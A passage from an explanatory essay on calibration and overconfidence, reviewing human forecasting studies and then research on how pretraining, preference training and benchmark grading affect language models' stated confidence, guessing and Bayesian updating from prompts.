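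A typical question is whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and people give their confidence on the 50% to 100% scale described earlier. Researchers then plot the share of right answers at each confidence level as a calibration curve. People who say 90% are typically right only 70% to 80% of the time. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) also point out in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that answers people call pure guesses are right more than half the time, and answers they call certain are sometimes wrong.

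On some tasks, people's confidence is no guide to their accuracy. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people whether European or Asian children had drawn certain sketches, and whether certain stocks would be up or down in three weeks. People got 53% of the sketches and 47% of the stocks right, and their confidence appeared unrelated to their accuracy.

### Hard and easy questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In 1962, Oskamp asked psychology undergraduates, clinical trainees and experienced clinical psychologists to read 200 personality-test profiles of male hospital patients and judge whether each man was a psychiatric or medical patient. The undergraduates were 78% confident on average and right 70% of the time. On the easy profiles, all three groups were underconfident, with 83% confidence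 and 87% accuracy.

Across 16 experiments with two-choice questions, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The correlation between the two was 0.91, so people did notice when the questions were hard, but they didn't lower their confidence enough.

Expertise seems to improve calibration only by making questions easier. Graduate students in psychology answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about other things. They got 76% right on each half and were no better calibrated on their own subject.

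### Three meanings of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that you know the truth. Two-choice quizzes mix overestimation with overprecision, because someone whose confidence averages 70% over ten questions is in effect predicting that she got seven right.

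Overestimation and overplacement usually go in opposite directions. Moore and Healy report that people overestimate their own performance on hard tasks but think they did worse than others. On easy tasks, people underestimate their performance but think they did better than others.

This can happen even if people reason well from limited information. Suppose a student expects scores of about 6 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is very hard and everyone scores 2. She knows she struggled, so she guesses she got 3. She knows less about how the others did, so she stays closer to her original expectation and guesses they got 4. She has overestimated her own score and wrongly ranked herself below the others. If the quiz had been so easy that everyone scored 10, she might have guessed 9 for herself and 8 for the others, which reverses both errors.

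It may therefore be a mistake to think of some people as generally overconfident. Li (2024) compared people's results on baseball forecasts, abstract puzzles and guesses of weight, and found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable across tasks. Overprecision might be stable, depending on how researchers measure it.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Overprecision is easiest to see when people give a range for a number. According to Moore and Healy, ranges that people are 90% sure of contain the right answer less than half the time. The table shows other results, from the review by Lichtenstein and colleagues.

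| Who gave the ranges | Number of ranges | Stated confidence | Contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard business students | 880 | 98% | 54% |
| Harvard business students | 500 | 99.8% | 60% |
| People shown past data | 414 | 98% | 58% |
| Weather forecasters, next day's high temperature | 132 | 75% | 73% |
| Weather forecasters, same task, second experiment | 432 | 75% | 79% |

The business students who were supposed to be almost certain of their ranges did hardly better than those aiming for 98%. The people in the third row also missed too often, even though the researcher gave them years of past figures for the quantities they were forecasting, such as the consumer price index. For 11 of the 14 questions, they would have had no misses if they had used the lowest and highest past figures as their range.

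People's calibration depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. When Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards asked some people to state the ends of a 98% range, 34% of the true values fell outside the ranges. They asked others for probabilities, such as the chance that Canada had more than 25 million people, and worked out the ranges from the answers. Only 5% of the true values fell outside those ranges, though people may have got a useful hint from the numbers in the questions. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) also reduced overprecision by making people give a probability to every part of the full range of outcomes (*A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*).

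People may trust their ranges even when those ranges are too narrow. Pitz asked six people for ranges that each had a one-third chance of containing the answer, and a few days later offered them bets based on those ranges. They strongly preferred to bet on the middle range, although in his other experiments people's middle ranges mostly contained the answer less often than they should have.

### Weather, politics and the economy

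Weather forecasters have the best calibration record. Between April 1967 and March 1968, the United States Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts from across the country. In one sample of more than 16,800 forecasts for the first of three upcoming periods, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequency of rain by an average of three percentage points. For the last period, the average difference was five points.

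Weather forecasters used to be less well calibrated. In 1,095 forecasts made in 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain that were too high over most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the forecasters were hedging, since people complain more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella they didn't need. The meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed the Bureau's better results partly to forecasters' growing experience with probabilities.

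Political experts have done much worse. Philip Tetlock asked them about events such as whether the Soviet Union would still exist in five years. Those who said they were at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time, according to Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*.

The published scores give only a rough idea of how well calibrated the forecasters in the last section's tournament were. Brier scores there ran on a scale from 0 to 2, and calibration accounted for about 0.02 of the difference between the worst group and the best. Even if the best group was perfectly calibrated, the worst group's probabilities must have been off by about 10 points in a typical forecast.

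Economists have also been far too confident in their forecasts. Campbell and Moore studied 16,559 forecasts made since 1968 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular survey of economists in the United States. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports that the economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. Wishful thinking doesn't explain this, since the study found little optimistic bias, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal (2024).

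These 16,559 forecasts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because many economists forecast the same few quantities, and one unexpected recession can make most of them wrong together. But a gap of 30 points over five decades is too large to dismiss as a few unlucky years. The survey's format doesn't explain the gap either. It asks economists to divide their probability among ranges that cover every possible value, as the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics describes, and Haran and colleagues recommend a similar format.

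In all these fields, calibration seems to depend on how far ahead people predict. Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed analyzed the same survey from 1982 to 2022 and found that economists were fairly accurate about the near future but overconfident about what would happen a year or two later, according to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). In a simulated factory, 32 graduate students gave ranges for events one, two or three days away. Outcomes fell outside their extreme estimates 7% of the time at one day, 24% at two and 32% at three.

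Weather forecasters also make similar forecasts every day and soon find out whether they were right. We can't tell how much each of these advantages contributes, because economists and political experts lack several of them at once. Quick feedback isn't enough on its own. An expert who predicted attendance for 175 film showings learned the result each time, but the actual attendance fell within his 50% ranges only 37% of the time, and he improved only in the first few days. Professional experience isn't always necessary either. In 1972, 150 Israeli students with no special expertise gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia. Their 1,921 answers were close to calibrated except near 0% and 100%, though 15 events is a small test.

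### Do trick questions explain overconfidence?

In the early 1990s, Gigerenzer, Juslin and others argued that people appeared overconfident because of how quiz questions were chosen. Suppose a woman judges which of two cities is larger by picking the one she has heard of, and this rule works for 80% of all pairs of cities. She is right to be 80% confident. But a quiz writer may prefer surprising questions, and if the rule works for only 60% of the pairs he picks, she will appear overconfident by 20 percentage points.

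When researchers drew questions at random from a natural set, overconfidence shrank or disappeared. Griffin and Tversky replied that random questions were easier, so the hard-easy effect would explain the result. Juslin and colleagues reviewed two-choice general-knowledge studies and found that the difference in overconfidence between random and selected questions was too large for difficulty alone to explain.

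Random questions can also make people seem better at judging their own answers than they are. Koriat (2018) argues that such questions may be why researchers think people can generally tell their right answers from their wrong ones. On pairs for which the woman's rule fails, she would be most confident when the rule most strongly favored the wrong answer.

### Noise and the hard-easy effect

Random error in people's reports can also produce overconfidence, and it can even make the same reports look underconfident. This may explain why people weren't sure enough in the bag experiments but were too sure in the quizzes. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) addressed this apparent conflict in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*.

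Suppose a man judges 300 claims. The correct probability is 90% for 100 of them, 50% for another 100, and 10% for the rest. When the correct probability is 90%, he says 90% three-quarters of the time and 50% the rest of the time. When it is 50%, he says 50% half the time, 90% a quarter of the time, and 10% a quarter of the time. When it is 10%, he says 10% three-quarters of the time and 50% the rest of the time.

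In a bag experiment, the researcher groups answers by the correct probability. When it is 90%, this man's answers average 80%, so he looks underconfident. In a calibration study, the researcher groups claims by the answer given. Of 100 claims that this man puts at 90%, 75 should be at 90% and 25 at 50%, so about 80 are true and he looks overconfident. If he had to call each claim true or false, tossing a coin when he was at 50%, his confidence would average 77% and he would be right 70% of the time.

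Harvey (1997) objects that people who explain overconfidence this way use the word for something different from what psychologists originally set out to explain. A patient whose doctor says 90% when 80% would be right has the same problem whether the doctor is biased or erratic. But the cause affects the remedy, because telling an erratic doctor to be less confident in every case won't make her estimates steadier.

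Juslin and colleagues argue that the hard-easy effect is mostly a result of how researchers measure confidence. On a scale from 50% to 100%, people who get half the questions right can't appear underconfident on average, and people who get all of them right can't appear overconfident. Luck also creates a false pattern because researchers calculate overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence. Suppose four people are 75% confident and would get 75% right in the long run, but on one quiz two score 80% and two score 70%. The lucky pair will look underconfident and the unlucky pair overconfident. When Juslin and colleagues corrected for both problems, the hard-easy effect almost disappeared.

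Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had partly guarded against luck by giving 93 new people questions that earlier groups had found hard or easy. The new people showed the same effect. Luck in the earlier groups can't explain that result, but misleading questions can, because they would mislead the new people too. Michael and colleagues, who found a hard-easy effect in language models, also consider noise the simplest explanation for the effect in people.

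### Looking for reasons to be right

Another explanation is that people mainly look for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen, an idea that Juslin and colleagues trace to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980). This would explain overconfidence but not underconfidence on easy questions, unless people somehow look for opposing evidence when a quiz is easy. Koriat and his coauthors also considered a simpler possibility, that people have a reasonable sense of which answers are right but are bad at expressing it as a percentage.

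Griffin and Tversky proposed that people notice how striking evidence is but neglect how much of it there is. *Known Unknowns* (2015) explains that this makes people overconfident when they have a little striking evidence and underconfident when they have a lot of unimpressive evidence.

Unfair question selection and noise explain nearly all of the average overconfidence on two-choice quizzes, leaving little for a mental bias to explain. Narrow ranges and overconfident forecasts are harder to explain this way. The survey of economists repeatedly asks about the same kinds of quantities, such as inflation, so trick questions aren't the cause there. Noise probably explains some of the economists' error, but their answers would have to be very erratic for it to explain all of it.

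### Updating and calibration in the same people

If people trust a source of evidence too much, we would expect them to both over-update and be overconfident. In the inflation example from the last section, each forecaster should have moved halfway toward her indicator. Assume that the errors follow a bell curve. If a forecaster trusts her indicator too much and moves 80% of the way, the ranges she calls 90% certain will contain the true figure only about 63% of the time. If she trusts it too little and moves only 20% of the way, her ranges will be slightly too wide and will contain the true figure about 93% of the time.

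Economists seem to make the first of these errors. In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, Broer and Kohlhas found that professional forecasters revise their forecasts too much overall, but over-react to some public information and under-react to other public information. A model in which forecasters are overconfident in their own information fits both findings. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) reach a similar conclusion about the Survey of Professional Forecasters in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*. Campbell and Moore found overconfidence in the same survey, so the two kinds of evidence agree about economists as a group. A more direct test would check whether the individual economists who revise too much also give ranges that are too narrow.

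Tetlock followed the same experts from their predictions to their reactions to the outcomes. According to Bet On It, experts who had more reason to be surprised by events stayed nearly as confident in their basic understanding of politics as those who had less. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives an event an 80% chance, while the rival theory gives it 50%. If the event doesn't happen, her confidence in the theory should fall to about 62%.

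Many of the experts who were wrong said they had almost been right, for example because the coup against Gorbachev could have saved Soviet communism, but experts who were right very rarely said they had almost been wrong. Explaining away misses but not hits leads to overconfidence, as with the observer who took in only confirming chips.

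## How well calibrated are language models, and what does training change?

People often have to judge their own confidence with little feedback, and experts can explain away the feedback they do get. During pretraining, a language model gets feedback on every probability it produces, under a scoring rule that favors accurate probabilities. Most later training scores only the model's answers, not its confidence in them. After this training, chatbots usually state too much confidence when asked how sure they are, although some models do much better than others.

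### Why text prediction favors calibration

Pretraining uses log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a certain word comes next in a share p of similar texts, and the model gives it probability q. The average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

If a word has probability p of appearing and a model gives it probability q, the slope of the expected log loss with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is zero only when q equals p. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like squared error, but it penalizes false certainty much more heavily. A model that gives 0% to a word that then appears has an infinite loss.

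Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend this reasoning to whole texts. Suppose the texts to which a model gives a probability above some cutoff make up 60% of real text, but the model gives them only 50% of its total probability. Raising all their probabilities slightly, and lowering the rest to compensate, would reduce the loss. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so a model flexible enough to make this change should end up with only a small gap between the two percentages. A small gap is a weaker property than a low ECE, because it concerns a single cutoff. A model that gave every text the same probability would also have it.

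Pretraining calibrates the model to its training text, and that text is not always true. If 30% of the texts on some subject repeat a myth, a calibrated text predictor gives the myth a probability of 30%. This matters less for exam questions, because the answers printed after them are mostly right.

Calibration doesn't prevent false answers. A model with no information about a person's birthday could assign equal probability to all 365 dates. Its probabilities would be calibrated, but if it had to name a date, it would be wrong 364 times out of 365, and the wrong date would read like any other statement of fact. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated text predictor has to make some errors of this kind. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for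 Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

### What post-training changes

Suppose developers reward the model with one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A question has two possible answers, and answer A is right in 70% of similar cases. The table compares the results of the two kinds of training for different probabilities the model might give answer A, assuming it uses that probability to pick its answer.

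| Probability given to A | Average log loss (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.70 |

Log loss is lowest at the correct 70%, but the reward keeps rising up to 100%, because every time the model picks B it gives up the better answer. The payment rule that gave respondents $1 times the probability they put on the true outcome has the same flaw. Training pushes the model toward 100%, though it may stop long before the model gets there.

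A right-or-wrong reward has no direct effect on stated confidence, since a correct answer earns one point whether the model adds "60% sure" or "99% sure". Stated confidence can still change as a side effect of training. Michael and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may teach models to sound more certain, because people prefer assured answers. Developers can also add a penalty for miscalibrated confidence, which a later section covers.

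The best-known early evidence concerns token probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked miscalibrated. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after reinforcement learning, also on questions with options A to D. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the later version was noticeably less so.

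A model can lose calibration this way without losing information. Kadavath and coauthors found that adjusting a single temperature largely restored calibration. Suppose post-training doubles all of a model's log odds, so that 70% becomes 84% and 90% becomes 99%. The probabilities are then too extreme but still in the right order, and halving the log odds restores them.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found the same pattern in four families of newer, small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. The study used 500 multiple-choice questions to compare two versions of each model. The first had learned only from example answers. The second had also gone through preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Overconfidence was higher in the second version in all four families, by an average of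 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. After temperature scaling, the two versions had almost the same calibration error and were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

These four models had between 3 and 8 billion weights. Their preference data effectively came from only two sources, so they are closer to two independent cases than four. Still, the result agrees with the earlier ones. Preference training seems to have made the probabilities more extreme without making them much less informative.

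### Does grading teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the way researchers grade models encourages unjustified guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would be right one time in four if it guessed the rest. It would score 60% with no errors if it answered only what it knew, and about 70% with 30 wrong answers if it also guessed. Most leaderboards would rank it higher if it guessed. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

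"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold in each question and a penalty for wrong answers that makes answering worthwhile only above that threshold. With a threshold of 90%, for example, a correct answer would earn one point and a wrong answer would lose nine. The paper calls on developers of the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a separate test for hallucinations would do little while all the others still rewarded guessing.

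The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from benchmarks. One way to investigate is to announce a penalty for wrong answers and see whether models become more cautious. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues described earlier, models almost never declined to answer, and their average scores on the harder tests fell well below zero as the penalty grew. Kalai and his coauthors ran a similar test for the Nature version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). According to Moon, the four leading models in that test declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they all scored worse than a model that never answered.

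Moon also showed that a model may decline for reasons unrelated to the threshold. With a 75% threshold in the prompt, 12 versions of small open models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one point. Without it, the models declined slightly less often at the higher threshold. On an average of 13.5% of questions, a model declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, which makes no sense as a response to the threshold.

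The models may not have known how likely they were to be right, so Moon gave them that probability and asked whether to submit the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two somewhat larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, scored 0.31 and 0.46, but they too declined hardly any more of their own answers when the threshold rose.

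These results don't refute the argument about grading, because developers trained the models under the old incentives. A student who has taken only exams without penalties may also guess too much on the first exam that has them. The results do suggest that adding a new rule to a benchmark won't make existing models follow it. Developers would have to train models to respond to it, but in a small experiment by Moon, one model trained on two thresholds behaved erratically at others.

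Grading also can't be the whole explanation for overconfidence. In the four model families above, overconfidence rose during preference training, which doesn't use right-or-wrong grades. Grading also explains only why a model answers when it should decline, not why it then states 95% confidence in its answer. A model could guess at every question and still be calibrated if, for example, it gave each guess a 25% chance of being right and a quarter of the guesses were right.

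### Eleven models and six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues tested what models say when someone asks for a probability. They used 11 models from 2024 and 2025, five of them sold as reasoning models. Average confidence in the preferred answer was 88%, and 79% of those answers were right. (The study's figures for individual models average lower, at about 81% and 72% when weighted by the number of questions, but the gap is the same nine points.)

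The next table, calculated from those individual figures, gives the average for each set of questions, with the lowest accuracy first.

| Questions | Average confidence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% |
| Life expectancy | 61% | 53% |
| Law-school logic problems | 84% | 59% |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| Reading comprehension from the SAT | 82% | 94% |
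| Multiple-choice science | 91% | 96% |

The models were overconfident on the four harder sets and underconfident on the two easier ones. People show the same pattern, called the hard-easy effect. In the first row, "accuracy" is the share of supplied answers that were true, and this share was the same for every model.

Some of the underconfidence may come from the format. Models had to divide 100% among four options on the reading and science questions, but gave only a single number on true-or-false questions. With four options, a model that leaves 4% on each of the three wrong ones has only 88% left for the right one.

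Calibration also varied widely between models. On the logic problems, four models got 95% or more right, with confidence ranging from 82% to nearly 100%. The other seven averaged 37% accuracy and 78% confidence. OpenAI's o3 was the main exception to the general overconfidence. Its average confidence was up to 22 points below its accuracy on trivia, logic, reading and science, and within two points of it on the other two sets. Claude Sonnet 4 was 96% confident on average in the supplied answers, barely half of which were true.

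The life-expectancy questions described earlier show the hard-easy effect most clearly because their true probabilities are known. Models were 34% confident on the hardest questions, where the true probability was about 10%, and underconfident on the easiest. For every ten-point drop in the best achievable probability, overconfidence rose by about seven points in chat models and by less than two in reasoning models. It rose by almost exactly ten points in Claude Haiku 3, which means that the model's confidence barely changed with difficulty.

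Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on this test, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Their guesses about age at death were hardly any better, with an average 54% chance of being close enough, against 53% for chat models. Confidence differed more, averaging 54% for reasoning models and 67% for chat models.

Memory may account for part of this advantage. The true probabilities came from public life tables that were probably in the models' training data. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers used to check the written reasoning, found strong evidence of actual table values in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. Recalling the right probabilities can make a model well calibrated about life expectancy, but it doesn't show that the model can judge its own errors on other subjects.

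Too few responses from those three models passed the check to support a conclusion. The other two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, almost never showed strong evidence of using the tables, though about 35% of Claude Sonnet 4's responses showed weak evidence. Among responses with neither kind of evidence, ECE was 0.037 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 0.071 for Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.084 for GPT-4o, the best of the chat models with a large number of such responses. The two reasoning models therefore keep part of their advantage, though Claude Sonnet 4's is small.

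Models also round their confidence, as people do, and chat models round more than reasoning models. On life expectancy, the share of confidence reports that were multiples of 5% ranged from 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 100% for several chat models, and Claude Sonnet 4 rounded almost every time. But rounding to the nearest 5% moves a number by at most 2.5 points, so it can explain only a small part of the chat models' calibration error.

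The researchers could compare stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The token probabilities tended to be higher and were usually slightly less well calibrated. This is consistent with the finding that pretraining favors calibrated token probabilities, because all three models had gone through post-training and wrote out some reasoning before choosing an answer.

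### Where does the error arise?

A model may state the wrong confidence because it has no information about whether it is right, or because it has that information but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*.

In one study of three families of models with 7 or 8 billion weights, researchers asked each question 50 times to measure how often the model answered correctly. They then trained a probe to predict that share from the model's activations at the end of the question, before it had written an answer. In the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the researchers had not asked the model about its confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for its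 confidence.

Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, one associated with higher accuracy and the other with higher stated confidence. If the model based its stated confidence on the accuracy signal, we might expect the two directions to be similar. The researchers compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-7B it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be about as unrelated.

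Two probes can point in different directions and still pick up related information, so the researchers also compared groups of ten directions for each signal. The average angle between the groups was 76 to 80 degrees, about what they found for random groups. But finding the directions by comparing average activations for high and low values gave a similarity of up to 0.26. The evidence supports calling the two signals nearly unrelated, but not completely separate.

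Results from the second method also suggested that the wording of the request matters. When one prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem, the similarity dropped as low as −0.63, so activations associated with higher confidence were associated with lower accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but they took these measurements at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The request to do both tasks may cause the problem, but the experiment doesn't show that reasoning does. Reasoning models did best on the life-expectancy test, where they reasoned and rated their confidence in the same response.

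Adding the direction for stated confidence to a model's activations raised the confidence it stated, and subtracting the direction lowered it. Directions taken from pretrained models also worked on their post-trained versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtraction lowered average stated confidence from 88% to 11%. Miao and Ungar conclude that overconfidence after post-training may be a "readout failure", in which the information exists but the model's words don't reflect it.

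This last experiment shows that the direction for *stated confidence* survives post-training, but the conclusion also requires the information about *accuracy* to survive, which the experiment doesn't show. Better evidence for that comes from the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, where Cacioli's probes separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did. The small effect of preference training on AUROC, once temperature is corrected, also suggests this. Cacioli also cites work by Zhao and coauthors, who identified circuits inside models that raise stated confidence on wrong answers.

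In small models, much of the error seems to arise when the model converts its internal signal of accuracy into a stated confidence. This is encouraging, because it should be easier to train a model to report information it already has than to give it new information about its own limits. But a probe of the model's activations is trained with an answer key, and even then it predicts accuracy imperfectly. Some overconfidence will remain wherever the activations contain no sign that an answer is wrong.

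### Newer models

Companies have released several generations of models since the ones that Michael and colleagues tested, and greater accuracy alone would change the results. Because of the hard-easy effect, a more accurate model may look calibrated or even underconfident on a test that made an older model look overconfident, without being any better at judging its own errors. A fair comparison would use questions that are equally hard for both models.

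Small models are still overconfident. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and Gemma4-E2B on a large set of math problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and confidence was concentrated at a few high values even when the answer was wrong. They then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalized miscalibration. Even after this training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard math test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

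For larger models, error rates give some indirect evidence. The blog Live in the Future lists results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, for three models from the first half of 2026. The reported "hallucination rate" was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The 86% seems to be a share of the questions GPT-5.5 didn't get right, rather than of all questions, because the model also answered 57% of all questions correctly. If so, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions and declined only about 6%.

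These figures are second-hand, and they measure how often models guess rather than calibration, because the models didn't state how sure they were. If the figures are roughly right, leading models differ greatly in how often they guess, even though their developers compete on much the same benchmarks. Developers would then have considerable freedom to discourage guessing even before the benchmarks' grading changes.

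## Do language models update correctly on evidence given in the prompt?

The tests in the last section mostly covered things the models could have seen in training. A prompt can also contain evidence that is new to the model, such as a patient's test results or a series of coin flips, and the model should change its confidence by as much as that evidence justifies. Models usually get the amount wrong when they answer immediately, but they can get it almost exactly right when they reason first, at least if the prompt states all the probabilities they need.

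### Is learning from a prompt Bayesian?

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples. Given "dog: chien, cat: chat, house:", a model will probably continue with "maison" without being told to translate into French. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. In 2022, Xie and coauthors proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. On this view, the model starts with a prior over the tasks that might have produced the text. Each example makes some tasks more probable and others less, and the model's prediction averages over the tasks that are still plausible.

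Pretraining gives some reason to expect this. Suppose the training text consisted of records of coin flips, each from a different coin, with every bias from 0% to 100% heads equally common. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the prediction with the lowest average log loss is

probability of heads = (1 + heads) / (2 + flips) = 8/12, or 67%

This is also the Bayesian answer for someone who initially thinks every bias is equally likely. That prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the count, so the answer is slightly below the observed 70%. A sufficiently flexible model trained on these records would learn to update correctly on coin flips, because that would minimize its loss. Real training text is much messier, so a general-purpose model may have learned a cruder way to update.

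The martingale property from the first section can be used to test a model's updating without knowing its prior. If a model generates more coin flips from its own probabilities and reads them back, its predictions shouldn't drift up or down on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes tested this in 2024 on artificial data, some like coin flips and some drawn from a bell curve. They found that the models of the time violated the property, according to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026).

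A real drift rules out exact Bayesian updating under any prior if the order of the flips carries no information. It doesn't show how large the errors are in practice. *From Drift to Coherence* also points out that researchers who see only a model's samples, not the probabilities behind them, have trouble telling a change in belief from random variation in the samples.

### One hundred coin flips

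*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) adapted the human bag task for seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The simplest version showed the model 100 flips, one at a time, of a coin with an unknown bias. The true chance of heads was 25%, 50% or 75%. The prompt gave the running totals and told the model to predict the next flip by answering A or B. The researchers compared the token probability for heads with the formula above. They asked each question twice, with the letters swapped, to cancel out any preference for one letter.

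The models usually moved their estimates in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly. But smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently went too far toward 0% or 100%. The prompt included the totals, so these errors can't be explained by losing count.

The wording of the task may explain some of the over-updating. The prompt asked for the next flip, not the coin's bias. As the last section explained, rewarding only right answers pushes a model to put all its probability on the likelier outcome, and larger models may have learned to do this in post-training. Such a model might still give the right figure if asked for the coin's bias. This can't explain why smaller models updated too little.

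The way the flips were divided into messages also affected the answers, though it shouldn't have. Qwen 2.5 3B, the most sensitive model, was off by an average of 26 points when the flips arrived one per message, 15 points when they arrived in groups of ten, and 18 points when all 100 arrived in one message. The effect was smaller in larger models.

### From a viewer's type to a rating

A second task tested whether models use what they infer. Samanta and colleagues sorted users of a movie-rating website into four types with different tastes. The prompt stated how common each type was and the average rating it gave to each of 50 movies, with labels in place of titles and genres. The model then saw one user's ratings and gave probabilities for the user's type and for the number of stars the user would give another movie.

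The table shows how far the models' probabilities were from the Bayesian reference. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so 0 means they are identical and 100 means they don't overlap.

| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 50 |
| Llama 8B | 62 | 40 |
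| Qwen 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |

Larger models were better at identifying the type, but their ratings were mostly further from the reference. The smallest Llama model did best on ratings, though it was among the worst at identifying types.

A model can score well on this measure without having picked up the users' tastes. Suppose the correct probabilities for one to five stars are 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15%. A model that gives each rating 20% is at a distance of 15, while one that correctly picks three stars as the most likely rating but gives it 100% is at a distance of 70. Small models may have scored well by spreading probability across the ratings, and large ones badly by putting too much on one rating, which would match the coin results.

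The reference also had an unfair advantage because it used each type's full distribution of ratings, including those for the new movie, while the prompt contained only averages and left the new movie out. Even a perfect reasoner with only the prompt's information would have done worse than the reference. But missing information doesn't explain why larger models did worse than smaller ones, since both had the same prompt. Some models predicted ratings better when the researchers added to the prompt the type that the model had judged most likely, though the gains were modest and uneven.

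### Twenty questions and invented proteins

The models in *BayesBench* had to answer without writing anything first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared answers with and without reasoning on two tasks. In the game of 20 Questions, the model asked yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. In the other task, set in an invented world of proteins, it chose laboratory tests to identify an unknown protein.

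In 20 Questions, no one can state the true likelihood of every answer for every animal, so the researchers checked models against their own likelihoods. Suppose two candidates remain, a seal and an otter, and the model starts by giving each a 50% probability. Asked separately about "Does it live in the sea?", it gives a "no" a probability of 10% for a seal and 70% for an otter. For "Is it heavier than a person?", it gives a "no" 40% for a seal and 95% for an otter. If both answers are "no", multiplying the likelihoods gives 0.04 for the seal and 0.665 for the otter, so the model should be 94% confident in the otter. If it gives the otter 60% when shown the whole game, that confidence is inconsistent with its own likelihoods.

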